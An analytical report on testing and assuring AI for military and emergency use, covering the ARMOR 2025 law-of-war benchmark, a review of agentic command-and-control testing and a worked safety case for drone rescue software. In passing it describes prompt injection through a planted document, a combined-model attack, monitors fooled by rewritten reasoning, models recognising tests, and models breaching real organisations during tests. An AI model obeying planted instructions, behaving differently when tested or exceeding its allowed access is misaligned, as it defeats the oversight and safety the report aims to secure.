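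Like the chip makers who objected to uprating, Anthropic said it would not support a particular use. But Texas Instruments let the buyer decide, while Anthropic wanted its limit to bind the buyer. A chip's temperature limit also comes with measurements, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons includes no measurement of how often the model would mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

The January memo had already opposed such limits. It requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The best argument for this is that elected governments should decide what their armed forces may do, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a product whose maker might object halfway through.

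However, a contract that permits a use, such as choosing targets, does not make the model reliable enough for it. The two sides could treat permission and reliability separately, with a contract that leaves the choice of lawful uses to the military but requires the maker to disclose its test results and known weaknesses for each use.

This would not settle the argument over surveillance. A model might track people extremely accurately, and Anthropic could object for that very reason. Testing can show whether a product works, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about whether anyone should use it that way. The department has to know whether a company doubts that its product will work or objects to the use itself, and it may find out less if companies learn that stating a limit can lose them a contract.

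### ARMOR 2025, a test of military rules

A model that helps plan lawful operations also has to answer questions about the law correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US law of war manual, a Marine Corps training document on the rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if troops take feasible precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

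The researchers had Claude, GPT and Gemini models write the questions from passages of the rules. Software removed near-duplicates, and people checked that the source text supported each answer. The questions cover 12 categories, including the treatment of detainees and the identification of hostile forces. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The paper lists scores for 20 models, some of which are shown in the table.

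| Model | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0% |

Models did better at recognising facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing one value against another. Even the stronger ones scored lower on questions about moral reasoning and detainees. The models refused 33 times in more than 10,000 answers, and words such as "engage" seemed to set off some models' safety filters. Johns and colleagues counted any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a few of the refusals may have been formatting errors. They also checked the questions to avoid violent content, so real orders might lead to more refusals.

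The scores may overstate what the models know. In the question about 15 civilians, one wrong option bans any attack that harms civilians, and the other allows the attack "without restriction". A person who had never read the law of war could guess that the carefully qualified option was right. But the models the department is now buying may do better, because most of the tested models are older or smaller.

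Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use the benchmark to screen models, though they warn that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. Officers could reasonably reject a model that gets one rule in five wrong. But passing is only weak evidence that a model is suitable, because it can state the rule on excessive harm correctly and still badly underestimate how many civilians are in a building.

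### Why agents are harder to test than models

ARMOR 2025 scores single answers, but an agent takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the later ones. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, independently of the others, and never notices its mistakes, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time.

When the department launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how much such testing could show. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

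| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | The agent makes up new sequences of actions |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and other systems | New ones can join after the tests |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memories carry over between runs |
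| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memories alter behaviour without any new version |
| The goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents send each other messages that no tester wrote |
| A person can follow what the system is doing and step in | The agents may act too fast, and change too much, for one person to follow |

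The first assumption fails in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent recommends moving a repair team between rear areas and also moving the unit that protects the main attack, which would leave the attack exposed an hour before it starts. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

Buying a fixed version of a model offers less protection when the agent using it has a memory. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a map of ships and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The agent stores its own guesses alongside sensor reports. If it guesses on Monday that a ship is laying mines, the officer on duty on Thursday may mistake the guess for an observation. Checking the model file's fingerprint would not reveal the problem, because the file has not changed. The navy could erase the memory after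 every watch, but it bought the agent partly to track events across watches.

An agent that uses tools to choose its own sources may consult radar in one test and satellite images in another. If it does worse in fog, the tester cannot easily tell whether the fog or the choice of source was responsible. The agent may also obey instructions contained in text it retrieves. An enemy could plant a document that tells the agent to ignore vehicles on a certain road, and a program that checks only the document's format would let it through.

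Adding one tool can make a harmless agent dangerous. An agent that can only read reports might misinform an officer, but the same agent with access to a messaging system could send orders. Test boundaries can also fail. Richard and colleagues cite incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests.

Delegation can create faults that no single agent has. If a planning agent asks one helper to plan supplies and another to plan air strikes, each plan may be sound on its own, but the supply plan might have the troops moving on Tuesday and the strike plan might have them moving on Wednesday. Testing each helper alone would not reveal the conflict, though human staff officers would probably have noticed it while talking to one another.

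The review cites an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker and no military system, so its figures do not carry over to military use, but it does show that combining individually safe models can produce an unsafe system. Another study in the review examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs, so any difference a buyer found between two such designs might be due to chance.

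Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from published descriptions and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The point about memory hardly depends on such evidence, though, because developers give an agent a memory so that what it remembers can change how it behaves.

### Narrower claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for command and control. They think testers could support several narrower claims if some immature methods improve.

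Testers could show that an agent works in one stated role, such as proposing supply routes for a brigade, under stated conditions. This approach comes from driverless cars, where the stated conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). Weather and road types are fairly easy to list, but the approach is harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to create conditions that are not on the list.

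They could also show that the agent reaches its answers by acceptable steps. An agent might name the right target after reading an out-of-date list, and a test that marked only the answer would pass it. Reading every step is slow, so developers often have another language model do it. These checkers need testing too. In one experiment that the review cites, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the checker's rate of false positives rose by up to 90%.

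Hard limits are the most promising of these ideas for dangerous actions. A separate, ordinary program examines each action before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, it could block any message to a weapon unless the message includes an authorised officer's code. Engineers can test this program thoroughly even if they cannot predict what the agent will attempt. But the rule has to be precise, and nobody can yet write a program that checks whether a plan matches what the commander meant.

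A fourth claim concerns how much the agent's behaviour varies across identical runs. Suppose testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the agent succeeds in 900 of the 1,000 runs. If it fails occasionally in every scenario, staff could run it several times and compare the results. If it fails every time in five scenarios, repeating the run would only make staff more confident in a wrong answer. Testers should report the results for each scenario as well as the average. The scenarios should also look like ordinary work, because some models can recognise a test.

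Some evidence can come only from use. The military could keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when tested, and periodically give the same inputs to that copy and the agent in use. A growing difference between their outputs would show that the agent's memories had changed its behaviour, but not whether the change was for the better. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to have expiry conditions, and a named person to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Results might expire after 60 days, for instance, or as soon as the agent gained a new tool. Under the January memo, a new model could arrive before the 60 days were up, and the military would have to repeat most of the tests.

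The review leaves human supervision for later research because measuring it requires experiments with people. Yet the department's assurances about Agent Network depend on that supervision. If the system offers an officer 60 options an hour, nearly all of them good, the officer has a minute for each and may soon approve them out of habit. Earlier research on automation found that people watch a system less closely, and recover worse when it fails, the more reliable it is in routine work.

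Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject an option, and why. An army could also test its officers during an exercise by slipping in options it knows are wrong, such as a strike on a hospital, and counting how many they approve.

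## The evidence needed before deployment, worked through for one system

Suppose a rescue service in Finnish Lapland wants to buy software that spots people in drone pictures. The maker tested it on daytime scenes in a temperate climate, where it missed 1% of the people in view. The service would use it in winter, when the sun may not rise for weeks and a lost skier may lie half covered by snow. If the software flags nobody in an area, the service will rule out that area and search elsewhere, so a missed person could die. The example and its figures are invented.

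The service can set out its reasons for trusting the software in an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when it deals only with safety. The claim is what must be true, such as that the software finds people in snow. The evidence is what somebody has measured or observed. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A test in which the software found 99 of 100 people in a summer meadow is good evidence, but in its argument the service would have to explain why the result should hold on a frozen lake in the dark.

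### How AMLAS and UL 4600 apply the idea to machine learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a trained model. The method has six stages: deciding what the model must do for the whole system to be safe, turning that into measurable requirements, collecting data, training, verification, and installing the model in the system. At each stage the developer keeps records and writes part of the safety argument.

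The second stage takes some care. In one of York's examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. For the rescue service, "find people" might become "flag each visible person at least once while the drone passes over".

AMLAS assumes that the developer builds the case. The rescue service could do the first two stages and the last two itself, but only the developer can document the data and the training. Verification suits a buyer well because it requires test data that the development team has never seen and a log of how the testers kept that data from the team.

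Gathering this evidence takes considerable work even for a small system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. The car existed only in a simulator and the operational design domain (ODD) was deliberately minimal, but the safety case still needed 34 items of evidence and documentation. The team also had full access to its model, an advantage the rescue service would not have.

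UL 4600 requires an assurance case for driverless vehicles but prescribes no tests and sets no pass marks. It provides long lists of hazards and conditions to consider. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true. The rescue service could apply that last requirement by hiding volunteers in the snow every month and counting how many the software finds.

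### How a safety case can hide a danger

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). He said in a speech that the work produced a lot of paper and missed obvious risks (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*).

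The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An author who has to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson suggested that safety cases might do harm regardless of what they cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some of the criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. At the rescue service, an official who has already promised the drones to the mayor might collect ten videos in which the software found someone in snow and never ask how many people it missed.

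One remedy is to search for doubts as part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls these doubts defeaters and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video in which the software missed a skier. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because all the test pictures were taken in summer, though the claim may still be true. The team must refute each doubt, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has done this for every doubt it has identified.

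*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form, based on 46 earlier papers, for recording doubts. In one example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The rescue service might fill in a similar card.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The software may miss people partly covered by snow |
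| Who raised it, and when? | A mountain rescuer, while reviewing version 3.2 before purchase |
| Why does it matter? | The maker's pictures show whole bodies, and half-buried people are in the most danger |
| Where does it apply? | Searches during or after snowfall or strong wind |
| How will the service deal with it? | Test the software on partly covered volunteers, and have crews search such areas again |
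| What risk remains? | Crews may also miss people |
| When must someone look again? | After any new version, or if the software misses a volunteer in an exercise |

Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on only two systems and have not yet studied how well other people use them. A card also doesn't help with a doubt nobody has thought of. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored whether language models could suggest more doubts, but it would be better to start by asking an experienced mountain rescuer.

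The other remedy is independent review. Bloomfield and Rushby think outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but note that they usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawkins therefore wants the people writing the argument to look for challenges after each step, and allows several independent reviews along the way. The service could also ask someone with no stake in the purchase to write a countercase arguing that the software will miss people. If the countercase is easy to write, the service isn't ready to buy the software.

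### The claim, the version and the maker's documents

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, limit the main claim about any AI system to what it does "within its defined scope". The rescue service's claim might be:

"From November to April, on flights at 60 metres or lower in winds below 12 metres a second, version 3.2 flags at least 96% of the people in view on a single pass, with no more than six false alarms an hour."

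The service should also state in writing that the software cannot find someone who is completely buried, and that the 96% figure does not apply to people under trees. A crew that later sends the drone over a forest can then read that the figure doesn't apply there.

"Version 3.2" has to mean one fixed combination of model, camera, image compression and alarm threshold. The drone may be out of radio contact in the mountains, so the model must run on board. If the maker shrinks the model to fit the drone's small computer, the service should test the shrunken copy, because its outputs may differ from the original's. The service also needs to know whether the camera and battery keep working at -30°C.

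Next, the service asks the maker how many test pictures it used in each kind of weather and light, where the training pictures came from, and for the known failures and the history of changes. The maker may instead offer a technology readiness level, a rating from 1 to 9 of how mature a technology is. At level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment. But *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution.

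Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to judge how much a document is worth. If e is the evidence and c the claim, ask how likely e would be if c were true, and how likely it would be if c were false. One measure of the weight of the evidence is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that barely supports or undermines the claim, and negative for evidence against it. Suppose that software good enough for Lapland's winter has a 95% chance of doing well in the maker's summer test, and software that fails in winter has a 90% chance. The summer result then has a weight of 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. If the same two kinds of software had 90% and 5% chances of passing a test in snow, a pass would have a weight of 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting exact numbers on these chances, but even a rough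 comparison shows that the summer test is almost worthless here, however carefully the maker ran it.

### Testing in each kind of condition

The service now needs tests in its own conditions. Most of its searches take place in March and April, when the days are long and skiers are out. The service sorts the conditions into three bands of unfamiliarity, like those Lohn proposed, and uses old search logs to estimate how often each band occurs. It then hides volunteers in the snow, flies the drone over them and counts the misses.

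| Conditions | Share of use | Miss rate | Contribution to overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, person fully visible | 80% | 1% | 0.80% |
| Twilight or light snowfall | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Darkness, blowing snow or person partly covered | 5% | 30% | 1.50% |
| All conditions | 100% | | 3.05% |

The overall miss rate is 3.05%, within the claimed limit of 4%. Nearly half of the misses occur in conditions that make up only 5% of use.

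The service should count each pass over a person as one test, because the frames of one video are not independent. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues mention a detector that is right about 80% of the time on single pictures and takes a majority vote over several. If its mistakes were independent, a vote over five pictures would be right 94% of the time. But a person hidden by a snowdrift in one frame is usually still hidden in the next, so the real gain could be much smaller.

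Suppose the service flies 400 independent passes in each band. The margin on the overall miss rate, at 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, is approximately

1.645 × √[sum of share² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / 400] = 0.73 percentage points.

The service can therefore be 95% confident that the overall rate is below about 3.8%. Four-fifths of the variance in this estimate comes from clear daylight, because a small error in that miss rate affects 80% of use. Once the service has tested every band, extra passes in clear daylight would reduce the margin most. The calculation treats each band's share of use as known, although the shares are also estimates.

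The service should also stress-test the software in thicker snowfall and lower light than it expects, and at points in between. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe a network that predicts a car's stopping distance and is safe at every value tested except three, and they advise collecting more data around those three. Similarly, the drone software might work in daylight and under a searchlight but fail at dusk, when long blue shadows cover the snow.

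Testing in simulated snow costs less than testing in real snow but provides less convincing evidence. Borg and colleagues found their simulator particularly poor at producing images without pedestrians, which developers need to teach the model what to ignore. For instance, developers cannot use a simulator that contains no reindeer to measure how often the software mistakes a reindeer for a person.

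### When the hardest conditions have no tests

If the tests had taken place in a mild, bright week, the service would have no results for darkness, blowing snow or partly covered people. The other two bands would contribute 1.55 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The hardest band could add anything from 0 to 5 points, so the overall rate would be between 1.55% and 6.55%. The service could no longer support its claim of 4%, even though the software would be the same.

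The service could narrow the claim to the first two bands, where the average miss rate is about 1.6%, and leave the rest to its crews. Or it could spend a few more nights testing in the hardest band, which could change the refusal to an approval. The overall miss rate stays below 4% as long as the software misses fewer than 49% of people in that band. If the software missed 18 people in 60 passes there, the service could be 95% confident that the band's true miss rate is below about 41%. If the other two miss rates are treated as known, the overall rate would then be below 3.6%.

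The service needs a limit for each band as well as the overall limit. A system that meets the overall limit can still miss three people in ten on a dark hillside, which is too many to cross the hillside off after a single pass, particularly since people lost at night in a storm have the least time. If the misses were independent, three passes would reduce the miss rate from 30% to 2.7%. The service could test this by flying over the same volunteers three times. It would probably find a smaller improvement, because a person who is covered on the first pass will still be covered on the next two.

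### Detection, fallback and a staged trial

The drone also needs to detect when it is outside the conditions the service has approved. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes such detection as crucial as systems become more autonomous. In an example from AMLAS, a car measures the light and hands control to the driver if it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. The drone could do the same with a light meter, and also check for a frosted lens.

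When the check flags a pass, the software should mark the area "not searched" instead of "nobody found". A crew member can then watch the video, fly lower or send people on foot. Suppose the check flags 80% of the passes in the hardest band. Only 1% of all passes would then be in that band and unflagged. Even if the software missed every person on those passes, it would wrongly report "nobody found" on at most 2.55% of all passes, compared with 6.55% without the check. A good check could therefore keep the service within its limit before anyone had measured the miss rate in the hardest band. Testing the check requires flights in bad weather, but it doesn't require volunteers to lie in the snow.

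The check makes more work for the crews. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the easier passes, the crews would have to search again after nearly 9% of all passes. In a storm, the check could flag almost every pass at once, so the service has to keep enough people to search without the software.

The service would start with a silent trial, which AMLAS calls a shadow deployment, like the one at Mass General Brigham. In the next stage, the crews would see the software's alarms but still watch all the video themselves. They would let the software clear areas only after that, and at first only in daylight. Before each stage, the service would decide how many misses would end that stage.

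Real searches alone would provide too little evidence. If the software spotted all 40 people who came into view during one winter, the rule of three would show only that it misses fewer than 7.5%, so the service needs the hidden volunteers at every stage. The crews should not know when an exercise is taking place, because they might watch the video more carefully than usual if they did.

### When approval lapses

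Kapusta and colleagues argue that any declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), in its review of earlier methods, criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, although AMLAS does require monitoring in service and says that developers must repeat the deployment stage for every update. The rescue service could write an end date and other conditions into its approval. Approval would lapse:

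- after any change to the model, camera, compression or alarm threshold, until the service has repeated the tests;
- if the hardest conditions rise from 5% to more than 8% of use, because the overall miss rate would then exceed 4%;
- if the software misses more volunteers in the monthly exercises than the limit for that band allows;
- if the service starts flying over forest, at sea or higher than 60 metres;
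- at the start of each winter, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The annual limit is a judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* notes that there is no consensus on how often to retest deployed models. One winter is a convenient interval because the service can retest in early November, before the main season.

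Someone also has to be responsible for the approval, as Richard and colleagues recommend for military agents. This person should have the authority to take the software out of use without the buyer's permission. Otherwise, people are likely to stop enforcing the conditions while the approval is still in effect.

### What the EU's AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for them. Software that only marks possible people on a screen might not count as high-risk, but it probably does if its results are used to decide where rescue teams go first.

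Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its maker, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system before it goes into service, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors caused by the surroundings, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Neither article sets an acceptable miss rate. A provider could meet the Act's wording with a single average figure, though that would be poor evidence of robustness.

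Under Article 25, a buyer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. If the maker sold the drone software for counting hikers in national parks and the service used it to direct rescues, the service would take on the maker's duties, including the tests and technical documents. The maker would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious maker can include such a statement in its terms, which would leave the buyer to carry out all these duties with little of the information it needs.

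If the maker already sells the software as a high-risk rescue tool for temperate daylight, however, moving it to an Arctic night does not change that classification. The service would normally remain a user and have to follow the maker's instructions, so flying at night would break the rules if the instructions allowed only daylight. If the instructions didn't mention light or snow, the service would get much less warning from the Act, although the technical problem would be just as serious.

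Even if the service were the provider, it would probably not need an outside reviewer, because providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses on the high-risk list, including emergency dispatch. This leaves the case open to the confirmation bias that Leveson criticised.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that used the drones solely to find its own wounded soldiers would therefore have no duty under the Act to test them in snow.

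### What US rules require of federal agencies

If the National Park Service in Alaska bought the system, it would have to follow M-25-21, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that clears an area without a person watching the video would probably count as high-impact. If a ranger watched all the video and treated the alarms as hints, the Park Service could argue that the software was not high-impact.

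The memo requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. If an agency can't access the model or its data, as can happen with closed commercial products, it must test another way, such as by sending the system inputs and observing its answers. Flying the drone over hidden volunteers would meet that requirement.

The agency must also write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review within the agency, a plan for reassessment and a formal acceptance of the risk. It must then monitor the system, train the people who use it and keep a person accountable. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing high-impact systems comply or stop using them. On paper, these requirements are closer to the rescue service's assurance case than the EU's rules are, because they make the agency that uses the product responsible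 for testing it.

The memo sets no miss rate or number of tests either, and it has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, which would help the Park Service run a shadow deployment but could let it put off the full tests. The memo does not cover national security systems, including the classified military networks that now run commercial models.
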